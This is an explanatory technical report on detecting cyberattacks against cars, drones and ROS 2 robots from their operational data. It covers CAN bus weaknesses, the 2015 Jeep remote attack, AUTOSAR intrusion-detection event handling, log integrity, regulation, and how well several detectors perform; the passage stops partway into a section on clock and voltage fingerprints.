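# Securing vehicles and robots by analysing their operational data

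## The machines, the attacks on them and what their data can show

A modern car has a network of small computers connected to its engine, brakes and steering. Drones and warehouse robots have much the same design, but with rotors or arms. Sensors measure the surroundings and the machine's own motion, computers turn the measurements into commands, and actuators (brakes, motors, valves) carry out the commands. Operational data, also called telemetry, consists of the network messages, sensor readings, commands, software logs and positions that a machine records while it works.

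Engineers have long used such data to find faults. Security teams use it to find attacks, and regulations in some markets now require carmakers to do so. The data can reveal an attack because whoever takes over part of a machine usually wants it to do something it would not otherwise have done, which tends to leave a trace. An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors data for signs of an attack and raises an alarm. But the attacker may be able to write to the same data. Many detectors also learn what is normal from past recordings, which an attacker may have tampered with too.

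### One braking decision

For example, a car with automatic emergency braking may be travelling at 100 km/h when the vehicle ahead slows sharply. The car's radar and camera take new measurements many times a second. A driver-assistance computer combines these into a detected object, links detections from successive frames into a track, and extrapolates the track a few seconds ahead. If the other vehicle's predicted path conflicts with the car's own, the computer plans to brake.

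That computer usually controls the brakes indirectly, by sending a message to an electronic control unit (ECU), one of the small computers that run functions such as the engine or brakes. A car may have 70 ECUs. In many cars the message travels over the CAN bus, shared wiring that carries every message to every ECU connected to it. Bosch introduced CAN in 1986. Classic CAN runs over two wires at up to one megabit per second. Its messages consist mainly of an identifier and at most eight bytes of data, and contain nothing that proves who sent them. The identifier indicates what the message is about, such as a requested deceleration, and how urgent it is. If two ECUs start transmitting at the same moment, the message with the lower identifier goes through and the other ECU waits.

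The brake ECU picks out the messages it needs by their identifiers, reads the requested deceleration and operates the valves that build up pressure. Wheel-speed sensors measure the slowdown, and an ECU broadcasts the new speeds to the rest of the car. A single stop therefore shows up as an object in the radar data, a request on the bus, a rise in brake pressure, a fall in four wheel speeds and a deceleration in the accelerometer data. When the car is working normally, these signals agree and appear in the right order within a fraction of a second, and much of attack detection consists of checking that they do.

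CAN is rarely the only network on board. *Securing automotive data flow* (Wu, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 77 studies, lists three others: LIN, a slow and cheap bus for wipers and climate control; FlexRay, a faster one for steering and driver assistance; and automotive Ethernet, for data-heavy functions such as infotainment (audio, navigation and media). Gateways pass messages between these networks, and a telematics unit connects the car to the mobile network. Gateways and telematics units are useful places to collect data, but Wu and colleagues point out that they are also prime targets for attack.

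The chain in a drone is shorter and quicker. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and described an architecture common to self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, consisting of perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control. A drone depends most on its inertial measurement unit, the accelerometers and gyroscopes that measure its motion. If it has to stop short of a wall, a planner sets a new path, a high-level controller follows that path at 100 to 250 updates a second, and a low-level controller keeps the aircraft stable by adjusting the rotors. In PX4, a widely used autopilot, the low-level controller runs at 400 updates a second, or one every 2.5 milliseconds, which is too fast for a remote analyst to intervene.

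Many ground robots run on ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, software through which a robot's programs exchange messages. Each program, or node, publishes messages on named topics, and any node that subscribes to a topic receives them. For example, a laser-scanner node publishes distances, a planning node reads them and publishes a velocity of zero, and the motor driver, which subscribes to the velocity topic, stops the wheels. This design resembles CAN and has the same weakness. ROS 2 has security functions that restrict who may publish what, but they are off by default, and without them any program that joins the network can publish a velocity.

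### Where attacks enter, and the traces they leave

An attacker with access to a car's internal network can send messages under another unit's identifier. In the simplest version of this attack, the real unit keeps transmitting, so messages arrive too often or two values for the same quantity alternate. This is fairly easy to detect because most CAN messages repeat on a fixed schedule. In a masquerade attack, a compromised unit sends the false messages while the attacker suppresses the real unit's own. This is harder to detect because the number of messages per second can stay exactly right. The remaining evidence is small irregularities in timing or voltage, and contents that conflict with other data from the car, such as a wheel speed that drops while the accelerometer registers no braking.

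Other attacks tamper with the physical signal reaching a sensor rather than with the network. A radio transmitter can imitate navigation satellites, and a laser can add false points to the picture from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light. The resulting messages still come from the right unit at the right time, but the values in them are wrong. These attacks show up in the data as a disagreement between two sensors, or between a sensor and a model of how the machine moves. The difference between a measured value and the model's prediction is called the residual, and a large or persistent residual is grounds for suspicion.

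Fooling a sensor does not always cause a crash, but much of the research literature does not clearly separate the two. Zhang and colleagues examine an attack that creates a phantom vehicle in lidar data to make a car brake for no reason. A phantom within about five metres would trigger hard braking directly, but it is still difficult to produce against modern sensors and robust detection software. They judge a phantom at medium range more feasible. It has to move plausibly and persist over many frames, after which the car's prediction software can wrongly predict an imminent collision. This helps defenders somewhat, because a detector has many frames in which to spot the phantom, and a real vehicle should also appear in the camera images at the same spot.

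Attackers can also target a vehicle through the messages it receives from other machines. Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio messages carry positions, speeds and warnings between vehicles, and between vehicles and roadside equipment. The contents of a false report can reveal it, for example when a position changes more between two messages than any car could have driven. A false report can also contradict the receiving car's sensors, for example by placing a stationary vehicle in a lane where the radar detects nothing. That comparison is not possible for hazards out of the sensors' range, such as those around the next bend, and warning of such hazards is a large part of V2X's purpose.

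Finally, an attacker can target the cloud services and phone apps connected to a vehicle instead of the vehicle itself. Wu and colleagues describe a flaw that security researchers discovered in Subaru's Starlink service in 2024. It let an attacker control cars remotely with only a number plate or an owner's basic details, and it exposed a year of precise location data. Subaru patched it quickly. In such an attack, the car receives a correctly formatted command from the manufacturer's real server, so its own records may look ordinary. If the attacker only copies data, the car's records contain no evidence of the attack. The evidence is on the server, where one account sends commands to cars it has no connection with or looks up hundreds of them in an hour.

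### The Jeep demonstration of 2015

The best-known case, a remote attack on an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee, combines several of these routes. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) describe how they connected to the infotainment unit over the mobile network, through a port that should have been closed, and from there reached the CAN bus. Researchers had shown from 2010 onwards that messages injected into a car's CAN bus could affect its physical systems. The Jeep attack refuted critics' objection that the attacker would have to be in or near the car.

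The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a public notice about the flaw, lists the effects. Valasek and Miller could disable the transmission, so that the driver had to stop and restart the car. At low speed they could kill the engine, apply the brakes abruptly or disable them. They could turn the steering wheel only in reverse. The limits are instructive, because they came partly from safety systems in the car that hindered dangerous commands at higher speeds. (A year later the same pair reported a way around some of these limits; Fiat Chrysler maintained that it gave no new way in from a distance.)

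On July 23, 2015, Fiat Chrysler and the mobile operator Sprint blocked remote access within the mobile network, which required nothing of the owners. The company also recalled about 1.4 million vehicles for a software update, which took much longer. A year later, 1,134,759 of 1,416,709 vehicles (80%) had the remedy, according to *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The CERT Coordination Center also recommended that manufacturers isolate safety-critical systems from infotainment and remote communications or tightly limit access to them.

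NHTSA investigated whether anyone had used the flaw in a real attack and found no confirmed case. *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, its summary of the inquiry, counts 30 complaints and field reports from owners who suspected hacking. Twenty-six of them came in after a magazine had described the demonstration. Three concerned stalled engines, one concerned sudden acceleration, and none concerned the steering and braking effects that the researchers had shown. These findings are reassuring, but complaints only include what drivers noticed, and an engine that stalls because of a forged message feels much like one that stalls because of a bad sensor. A recording of the bus traffic would be the natural way to distinguish the two.

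### Where the weaknesses lie now

In a study published in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026, Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 vulnerabilities in automotive software reported from January 2022 to September 2024. External applications accounted for 36.2% of them, chip systems and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics for 14.8%, according to *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026). *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the share in apps, websites and cloud services has nearly tripled since the previous decade, and that about 45% of the 413 were rated high severity.

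Some of the flaws are basic. In *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026), Basu mentions passwords that nobody had changed since installation. The same article recalls a leak that came to light in December 2024. Data on around 800,000 electric cars from Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda, including precise positions and owners' home addresses, had been open to anyone on the internet for months. The fault was in the cloud service to which the cars uploaded their data, so the leaked material was itself operational data.

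These percentages count flaws that somebody found and reported, so they don't measure the odds of an attack. Researchers can probe a website without buying a car, which may well inflate that category. Öz notes that only 17 automotive flaws from the study period appear in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The shift still matters when deciding where to put a detector, because an IDS that reads only the CAN bus cannot monitor the systems that now contain the largest group of reported flaws.

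### Why encryption and authentication do not suffice

Nothing in a CAN message proves who sent it. Authentication adds that proof. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key and attaches it, and the receiver discards the message if the code does not match. Encryption also hides the contents from eavesdroppers. Both are worth having, although a CAN message's eight bytes of data leave little room for a code and older ECUs cannot check one.

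Authentication establishes that a message came from a holder of the key and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its contents are true. If an attack makes a lidar unit detect a phantom vehicle, the unit will still correctly sign the false distance.

Authentication also doesn't help much once an attacker controls a legitimate unit, such as the Jeep's infotainment system. An authenticated unit would hold valid keys, so whatever it sent would pass the check. Authentication can still limit the damage, since a compromised infotainment unit without the brake controller's key could not imitate the brake controller. But defenders have to detect false readings and captured units from message contents and behaviour.

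### The vocabulary of detection

Signature detection compares data with descriptions of known attacks, such as a sequence of diagnostic commands that should not appear while a car is moving. It gives few false alarms and a clear reason for each one, but it misses attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection models normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so it may detect new attacks. It also flags departures that are not attacks, such as those caused by a worn sensor, an icy road or a recent software update.

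A detector may follow rules that engineers wrote or learn from data. In supervised learning, the training examples are labelled "attack" or "harmless", and the detector learns to tell them apart. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the detector learns the structure of the data, usually on the assumption that nearly all of it is harmless. Supervised detectors tend to do well on the kinds of attack in their training set, but confirmed attacks on moving vehicles are so scarce that researchers mostly stage their own.

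Three numbers describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of attacks that trigger an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. Suppose a test contains 50 attacks and 950 harmless stretches of driving, and the detector raises an alarm on 45 of the attacks and 19 of the harmless stretches. Its detection rate is 90%, its false-positive rate is 2% and its precision is 45 out of 64, or 70%. On the road, where attacks are far rarer than one in twenty, precision would be much lower even if the other two rates stayed the same.

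Published results often give accuracy instead, which is the share of all cases that the detector classified correctly. Wu and colleagues cite accuracies of up to 99.5% for detectors on the CAN bus. Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test messages were attacks. If one message in 200 were an attack, a detector that never raised an alarm would also score 99.5%.

All of these numbers measure how a detector performed on the data its developers tested, and an attacker will try to supply different data. Evasion means shaping the data at detection time so that a trained detector misclassifies them. Poisoning means corrupting the data or model updates that a detector learns from, so that the resulting detector is faulty.

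## Collecting operational data and sending it to analysts

A car discards most of its operational data almost immediately, because its ECUs do not need old readings, such as last week's wheel speeds, to control the car. A detector can only use recorded data, so security teams build a pipeline that selects some of the data, interprets it, makes it small enough to send, and stores the result with enough context for an analyst to understand it months later. Most of these steps permanently discard some information.

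### From raw signals to readable values

Designers choose which signals to record based on the attacks they want to detect. To detect a forged braking request, a recorder must capture both the request and the signals that should follow it, such as brake pressure and wheel speeds, which show whether the car actually braked. Signals from a different network are especially useful because an attacker who controls one bus may not control the other.

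Every recorder also needs a clock, and the clocks must be synchronised. If the radar computer's clock runs a tenth of a second ahead of the brake ECU's, the recording may show the car braking before the obstacle appeared, which looks just like a forged braking request. To prevent this, vehicles send the time from one master clock to the other computers. Recording a counter that only runs forwards also helps, because the distributed time can jump when the car corrects it or when somebody tampers with its source.

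The next step is to decode the data, because the bytes in a CAN message come with no description of what they mean. The manufacturer's signal database lists which bits hold which quantity and how to scale them. For example, two bytes with the value 10,000, at 0.01 km/h per step, mean 100 km/h. A software update can move a signal to different bits, and decoding an old recording with the new database then gives wrong values for that signal. A careful team therefore keeps the raw bytes and records which version of the database applies to them.

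### How a car turns findings into security events

The car industry has a common design for onboard filtering and reporting. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, publishes standards for vehicle software. Its *Requirements on Intrusion Detection System* (2025) divides an onboard intrusion detection system into security sensors, a manager, a local memory and a reporter.

A security sensor here is software, not a measuring device. It may be a firewall that blocks a packet, a communication module that receives a malformed message, or a detector that flags an implausible wheel speed. The sensor reports the type of security event to the manager and can include a time, a count and context data, such as the message that triggered the report.

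The manager usually runs on the same ECU as the sensor and decides what to pass on. Engineers set a reporting mode for each type of event: the manager can ignore it, keep it without context data, keep it in full, or let it skip the filters. For a car's more powerful computers, AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager for Adaptive Platform* (2025) defines four optional filters, which run in this order:

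1. The state filter drops events that mean little in the machine's current state, for example during a workshop update.
2. The sampling filter passes only one event in every *n*, starting with the first.
3. The aggregation filter merges all events of one type within a set interval into a single event with a count.
4. The threshold filter drops events until their number within an interval reaches a set minimum.

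An event that passes every active filter is a "qualified" event, which the manager stores, sends or both.

The filters can considerably change the evidence that analysts receive. Suppose 300 messages fail an authentication check within ten seconds, the sampling filter passes one in three, and the aggregation interval is ten seconds. The sampling filter passes 100 events, and the aggregation filter merges them into one event with a count of 100. An analyst who does not know the filter settings cannot tell that this is a third of the true number. The merged event keeps the time and context data of only the first or the last of the 100 events, depending on the configuration, so if the 300 messages had different contents, the contents of 299 are lost. A threshold of 150 would have removed the merged event altogether, because its count is only 100.

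The manager then sends the event to the reporter in a format that AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Protocol* (2025) defines. The shortest event is eight bytes long, so it fits into one classic CAN message. Those bytes identify the manager, the sensor and the type of event, and give the count. A timestamp, context data and an authenticator (a cryptographic code that lets the recipient check the event's origin) are optional. Only the sensor and the analysts' systems can interpret the context data, not the manager, so the newer version of the protocol adds a version number for the data's structure.

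A flood of security events could overload a car's network. The manager therefore limits how many events and how many bytes it sends per interval, and drops the rest. When it reaches a limit, it sends a report that is exempt from the limits, so analysts know that events are missing but not which ones. The local memory may still hold the dropped events, because the limits apply only to transmission. This memory is separate from the one for ordinary faults, and a workshop can read it later even if the car had no connection at the time.

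The reporter collects events from all the managers in the car, may add the car's position, and forwards them to the vehicle security operations centre (VSOC), the team and systems that investigate reports from a fleet. AUTOSAR does not specify the reporter, so each manufacturer has to decide how long to keep events when the car has no signal, what to send first when it reconnects, and how precise the position should be.

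### A data budget

Sending all the data would avoid these losses, but the volume is large. Suppose one CAN bus carries 2,000 messages a second, about half the capacity of a 500-kilobit-per-second bus. A recorder that stores each message in 16 bytes, with eight for the data and eight for the identifier and time, produces 32,000 bytes a second, or 115 MB an hour. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, they produce 11.5 TB daily. If each car instead sends fifty 200-byte events a day, the fleet sends 1 GB daily, about 11,500 times less.

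The CAN bus is one of the smaller data sources on board. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alhabib and Yadav, 2024) reports that a self-driving car's cameras generate 20 to 40 MB a second and its lidar 10 to 70 MB. Together they produce as much data in one to four seconds as the CAN recording does in an hour, which is too much to upload in full over a mobile network for security purposes.

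In the AUTOSAR format, 200 bytes have room for an event with seven recorded CAN messages, or 3.5 milliseconds of traffic. The basic event and a timestamp take 16 bytes, a typical 64-byte digital signature takes 66 with its length field, and the length field for the context data takes one, which leaves 117 bytes for the messages. From these an analyst can see which message failed a check, but not whether the brake pressure rose afterwards or what the gateway forwarded in the minute before.

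Events also record only what a sensor was already set to detect. If researchers publish a new kind of attack in June, a manufacturer usually needs full recordings to find out whether that attack happened in May.

There are options in between. AUTOSAR recommends a limit of 16 kB per event, enough for about half a second of bus traffic. A car can also keep the last few minutes of traffic in memory that it continually overwrites, and save the minute around an alarm, which takes 1.9 MB at the rate assumed above. The table compares the options for the same fleet.

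| What the cars send each day | Per car | 100,000 cars | Bus traffic kept around an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message on one CAN bus | 115 MB | 11.5 TB | All of it |
| 50 events of 200 bytes | 10 kB | 1 GB | 3.5 milliseconds |
| 50 events of 16 kB | 800 kB | 80 GB | About half a second |
| 50 events of 200 bytes, plus a one-minute recording from one car in 100 | 29 kB on average | 2.9 GB | One minute, in the selected cars |

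The last option seems like a good trade-off, but it depends on an alarm to trigger the recording. If no sensor detects the attack, the car overwrites the evidence a few minutes later.

### Analysis on board, in the cloud or split between them

Analysis on board the vehicle has access to every message and works without a network connection, such as in a tunnel. Only onboard analysis can be fast enough to affect a braking decision. But an ECU has little memory and computing power to spare, and it has no data from other cars. An attacker who takes over the computer running the detector may also be able to switch the detector off.

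Cloud analysis lets analysts compare vehicles across a fleet. One car rejecting a diagnostic command is unremarkable, but 400 cars rejecting the same command within an hour suggest a coordinated attack. Analysts can also run large models, combine data sources and search old data again. An attacker who controls only the car cannot alter or delete records that have already left it. The drawbacks are delay, cost, gaps in coverage and a large central store of sensitive data.

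In most of the designs in this section, the car detects and summarises events and the cloud compares them. This works better if analysts can request more detail. AUTOSAR lets authorised software or a diagnostic tool change the reporting mode while the machine is running, so a VSOC could switch one type of event from brief to detailed in the cars it suspects. Because the same setting can turn reporting off, the manager restricts which programs may change it and raises a security event when it refuses one. Federated learning, another kind of split design, leaves the raw data on the machines and sends only model updates. A later section covers its risks.

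### Logging on drones and ROS 2 robots

Drones and robots, by contrast, usually produce detailed recordings but few security events. The PX4 autopilot normally opens a log file on its memory card when the operator arms the motors and closes it when the operator disarms them. The log contains sensor readings, estimated positions and motor commands, each recorded at its own rate, often lower than the rate at which the autopilot uses them. If the card cannot write data fast enough, the autopilot marks the resulting gap in the log.

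Developers designed these logs for tuning and crash investigation. People typically download them after landing, so they are of little use for in-flight warnings, and they are lost if the drone can't be recovered. The drone also sends a smaller set of data to its ground station by radio. A copy of that stream is worth keeping because an investigator can compare it with the log on the card.

The standard recorder on a ROS 2 robot, rosbag2, is an ordinary node that subscribes to selected topics and records each message with its arrival time. Decoding is easier than on a CAN bus because the messages have named fields. On a connection that tolerates losses, the recorder may miss messages that other nodes received, such as a velocity command that reached the motor driver. The arrival time can also differ from the time of measurement, so many sensor messages contain their own timestamp.

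Neither system has a standard equivalent of AUTOSAR's manager, which provides shared event types, filters and counts. A robot builder who wants security events has to write the node that produces them, and a warehouse with robots from three manufacturers will probably have to handle three formats. However, a robot that returns to a charging dock every night can upload whole recordings over the local network, which few cars can do.

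### Storing, joining and labelling

The receiving server should store each original message unchanged and keep the decoded version separately, so that a decoding error can be corrected later. The next step is to join the messages with other records by vehicle and time. Suppose 40 cars report unexpected diagnostic commands one morning. If repair records show that 38 of them were in dealers' workshops, where such commands are routine, analysts need to investigate only the other two. Analysts can also use repair records to explain why a car's signals changed overnight, for example because a mechanic replaced the brake ECU.

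Cloud records matter for attacks like the one on Subaru's service, where the evidence is on the server. Researchers have studied the connection between car and cloud less than either side alone. Wu and colleagues compared 13 earlier surveys and found none that covered the in-vehicle network, V2X and the cloud along with the data flows between them.

Analysts then label the data. A useful set of labels distinguishes attacks, authorised tests, faults, harmless behaviour and unresolved cases, and includes who chose each label and when. If unresolved cases are labelled harmless, a detector trained on them will learn to treat any undiscovered attacks among them as normal. Analysts may also have to change a label later, for example when an engine stall first blamed on a bad sensor turns out to have followed a forged message.

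Finally, the team assembles training sets. A set made only of security events omits whatever the sensors failed to detect and contains very little ordinary driving. Adding random samples helps with both problems. In the example fleet, one random minute a day from one car in 100 adds only 1.9 GB, and over a year the sample would include winter roads, worn parts and several software versions.

### Protecting the records

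An attacker who can edit the records can hide an intrusion or mislead the next detector. Digital signatures address part of this problem. The manager signs an event with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed it and nobody has altered it since. In the AUTOSAR design, the optional signature can stay with the event until it reaches the VSOC, so a compromised gateway on the route cannot change the event without detection.

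If signing fails, AUTOSAR requires the manager to log a warning and continue without a signature. This is probably the right choice, because the event would otherwise be lost. But the VSOC then needs a rule for unsigned events from cars that normally sign theirs. It should not trust these events, but it should keep them because the missing signature may be a sign of an attack.

An attacker who takes over an ECU could copy a signing key from its ordinary memory and use it for years. A hardware security module, a protected part of the chip, guards against this by signing data on request without releasing the key. However, while the attacker controls the ECU, they may still be able to get the module to sign false data.

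Signatures on single events do not reveal that somebody has deleted one. An append-only log can. One common method is a hash chain, in which each entry gets a short fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous fingerprint:

*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)*

Here *eₙ* is the *n*-th entry, *hₙ* its fingerprint, and *H* a hash function, for which it is practically impossible to find two inputs with the same output. If somebody removes or changes entry 40, the fingerprints from there on no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute all the fingerprints or delete the last entries, so the car should regularly send its latest fingerprint to a separate server. If anyone then rewrites earlier entries, the log will no longer match the server's copy.

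Versioning datasets extends the idea to training. For each version, the team stores fingerprints of the files, a list of the vehicles and periods they came from, and the versions of the decoder and labels. If the team learns that an attacker controlled twelve cars in March, it can look up which detectors were trained on data from those cars and retrain them without that data. Versioning makes the damage from corrupted data much easier to trace and undo, though it does not stop anyone from supplying such data.

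### Authentic records of events that never happened

Like message authentication in general, all of these methods protect a record only once it is signed and do not verify that the reading was true.

Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, demonstrated the problem on a Franka robot arm running ROS 2. They assumed that the robot's owner had installed a tampered third-party package, which ran the attacker's program with ordinary user rights on the robot's computer. The program altered messages before ROS 2's security functions authenticated and encrypted them, so the false messages went out as genuine. The attack needed no stolen keys and no change to the official ROS 2 software.

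The researchers had the arm perform a pick-and-place task 100 times with the security functions on and 100 times with them off. In every run the arm made unauthorised movements while the monitoring screen showed the normal task. The substitution was also hard to detect from timing. It delayed messages by less than 3 milliseconds, when readings were 33 milliseconds apart, and no messages were lost.

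They then tested whether four detectors could recognise the forged data from its contents. The first forgeries came straight from a simulator. In the refined set, the small fluctuations and the relations between position, speed and force resembled those of a real arm.

| Detector | Simulator forgeries missed | Refined forgeries missed |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that values stay within normal limits | 97% | 98% |
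| Checks that speed matches the change in position | 11% | 100% |
| Checks that the joints' small movements are related as in a real arm | 5% | 95% |
| Learned model of how readings develop over time | 13% | 87% |

Three of the four detectors did well against crude forgeries but badly against careful ones. Stricter settings might have caught more, but the paper gives no false-positive rates, so the effect on false alarms is unknown. The experiment also assumes that whoever checks the robot's work has no independent sensor, such as an overhead camera connected to a different computer. For the robot's own cameras, the researchers forged only an image of the finished task, because they considered it impractical to fake several live streams consistently.

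Shen and colleagues propose moving the signature to the sensor. A protected chip at the sensor would sign each reading as it is taken, along with a counter that only goes up, so a program on the robot's main computer could not forge readings or replay old ones. They did not build or test this. The design should stop the attack they describe, but not attacks on the physical signal, such as a lidar phantom.

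A cheaper measure is to restrict where software comes from. The researchers found about 4,400 ROS-related container images (ready-made software packages) from outside the main verified publishers. Users had downloaded them 7.6 million times, about a tenth of all downloads counted. The researchers say an attacker could distribute malicious images the same way, but do not suggest that these images are malicious.

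### Legal duties and privacy limits

The main rules for cars are in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The current text has been in force since January 10, 2025. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles, trailers, quads, and two- and three-wheelers, provided they have at least one electronic control unit (ECU). The EU has required it for new types of car since July 2022 and for all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not apply it.

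A manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system before it can obtain approval for a new vehicle type, and the certificate lasts at most three years. Under this system, the manufacturer must continually monitor vehicles after their first registration and be able to detect threats and attacks from vehicle data and logs. Vehicles of the approved type must log data that support detection and allow forensic analysis of attempted or successful attacks. The manufacturer must report its monitoring results to the authority at least once a year.

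The regulation does not set a minimum detection rate or list which signals to record. Authorities check the logging and detection measures mainly by reviewing documents. They also test sample vehicles to verify that the manufacturer implemented what it documented. A manufacturer that collects only security events can therefore comply if it convinces the authority that these events are enough.

Monitoring duties extend to vehicles that are no longer in production, for as long as any remain in operation. It is unclear who monitors them if the manufacturer goes out of business, a question Germany raised in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The site also lists a British proposal on companies that operate automated vehicles. Such a company may be able to send commands to a vehicle, but the regulation's rules on supplier risks do not cover it because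 it is the manufacturer's customer.

ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes how to organise cybersecurity work from a vehicle's first concept to its decommissioning, including monitoring and the evaluation of security events. The standard is voluntary, but the regulation's requirements map closely to it, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the Vehicle Certification Agency's guidance for manufacturers in the UK. Following the standard is therefore a natural way to prepare for approval.

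Most robots sold in the EU fall under the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers products with digital elements that connect to a device or network. The Act excludes cars and other vehicles under the EU's type-approval rules, and aviation products certified under EU aviation law, which can include larger drones. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Most other duties start on December 11, 2027. From then, where a product's risk assessment calls for it, the product must record and monitor relevant internal activity, such as access to data and changes to functions, and let the user opt out. The Act does not require robot makers to run an equivalent of a VSOC, and some robots may have no security log to examine because their users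 have opted out.

Privacy law limits what a pipeline may collect. UN Regulation 155 requires monitoring to respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers, "particularly with respect to consent", and leaves national and regional privacy laws in force. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to any data that can be linked to a person, which normally includes a vehicle identification number stored with a list of positions. A manufacturer needs a legal basis and a defined purpose, and may not collect more data or keep them longer than the purpose requires. The duty to detect attacks is a much stronger reason to keep the minute of data around an alarm than to keep a year of everyone's journeys. The Volkswagen leak showed that stored journey data can be exposed. Practical measures include replacing the vehicle identification number with a code, rounding positions and setting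 deletion dates.

Drivers can hardly check for themselves where their cars send data and what the data contains. *A car hacker’s gold mine for connected cars* (Laskov, 2026) describes a study in which US researchers captured the Wi-Fi and mobile traffic of 21 vehicles to find out. They succeeded only partly, because most of the traffic was encrypted.

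## Detecting forged messages inside a vehicle or robot

Nothing in a CAN message proves who sent it, so a detector has to compare the message's identifier, data and arrival time with normal bus traffic. Some detectors also measure the electrical signal on the wires. Each kind of evidence reveals only some attacks, so the choice of evidence often matters more than the choice of learning algorithm.

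### Message timing

Most CAN messages are sent on a fixed schedule, so the simplest detectors measure the gap between successive messages with the same identifier. If a brake message is due every 10 ms and an attacker adds forged copies at the same rate, the average gap falls to 5 ms. An alarm that triggers when the average drops below 7 ms detects the attack and still tolerates small delays.

The rule needs an average because single gaps vary. A forged copy may arrive 2 ms after one genuine message and 8 ms before the next, and genuine messages run slightly late when a more urgent message occupies the bus. If the detector averages the last ten gaps, seven gaps of 5 ms bring the average down to 6.5 ms, so the alarm comes about 35 ms after the attack starts. A single forged message does not trigger the alarm, because it only lowers the average to 9 ms.

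A masquerade attack that sends one forged message every 10 ms keeps the average gap at 10 ms, so the rule is never triggered. The message may be briefly missing from the bus when the attacker takes over from the real unit. *Supporting CAN Bus Anomaly Detection with Correlation Data* (Koltai, Gazdag and Ács, 2024) describes an earlier detector that looks for this interruption, and points out that if the detector misses it, the rest of the attack succeeds. Timing rules also don't work for messages that a unit sends only when something happens, such as a door opening.

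### The order of identifiers

Because units transmit on fixed schedules, message identifiers tend to follow one another in recurring patterns. A detector can store every short sequence of identifiers (an n-gram) that occurs in normal traffic and flag any sequence not in its table. If B always follows A, a forged C inserted between them produces two pairs that the table doesn't contain. The method needs little computing power and no knowledge of what the data bytes mean. It suits attacks that add or remove messages, such as flooding the bus or replaying old traffic, but is less suited to masquerade attacks, which leave the order almost unchanged.

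The normal order differs between car models, which is a serious limitation. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, ran five detectors on seven public datasets. They scored the detectors partly by F1, which combines precision and detection rate and is low if either is low. An n-gram detector reached an F1 of 99.9% on recordings from a Volvo V40, the dataset used in its original evaluation, but only 30% on an Opel Astra and 23% on a Renault Clio.

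### Payload values

Detectors can also examine the data bytes, or payload. Even without the manufacturer's signal database, they can use simple features such as how many different values a byte takes and how far it jumps between messages. An attacker who holds the engine speed constant makes the byte carrying it vary much less than usual. With decoded signals, detectors can also flag physically impossible changes, such as a car going from 50 to 120 km/h in 10 ms.

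These checks catch crude forgeries but often miss plausible ones. In *Control System Level Intrusion Detection on J1939 Heavy-Duty Vehicle Buses*, Jichici, Berdich and colleagues simulated attacks on a truck, including false speeds that start very close to the true value and drift away from it. Three common learning methods (nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests) largely failed to detect the attacks. One difficulty is that training recordings cover minutes or hours of driving, while a truck is driven for years and enters states that no recording contains. The researchers had more success with a model of the truck's control system, which is related to the models of motion in the next section.

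High scores on a single dataset can hide this weakness. In *CANGuard*, Sajib, Mia and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on sequences of data bytes, with labelled examples of flooding and of forged accelerator, engine-speed, vehicle-speed and steering messages. It reached 99.89% accuracy, but a much simpler version reached 99.33%, which suggests that these attacks are easy to separate from normal traffic. The researchers also deleted duplicate messages before assembling the sequences, so the network did not learn from the traffic as it appeared on the bus.

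### Relations between signals

In a given gear, road speed and engine speed rise and fall together. If an attacker lowers only the reported road speed, each value may look normal while the combination does not. A detector can catch this by measuring how strongly pairs of signals correlate, or by learning rules about which vehicle states occur together. Such checks are among the few ways to detect a masquerade attack from the data alone. They fail when the forged signal is unrelated to any others, or when the attacker changes all the related signals consistently.

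Koltai and colleagues' 2026 comparison gives a rough idea of how much the evidence matters. The table shows F1 scores for three of their detectors, combined across datasets.

| Attack | Order of identifiers | Traffic statistics | Relations between messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding the bus | 41% | 94% | 86% |
| Random messages | 15% | 43% | 79% |
| Forged messages under one identifier | 29% | 90% | 65% |
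| Changed signal values | 37% | 34% | 70% |
| Replayed messages | 26% | 3% | 51% |
| Silencing a unit | 4% | 6% | 14% |

As expected, the detector based on traffic statistics is excellent at detecting flooding but poor at detecting changed values. The poor results in the last row are more surprising, because an upper limit on the gap between messages should reveal a silent unit. The detectors probably miss silent units because they classify only the messages they receive. Koltai and colleagues conclude that carmakers should combine several lightweight detectors instead of looking for a single best one.

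### Clock and voltage fingerprints

In a masquerade attack, forged messages can arrive at the expected intervals and carry plausible values, but they still come from different hardware than the genuine messages. Small physical differences between electronic control units (ECUs) can reveal this.

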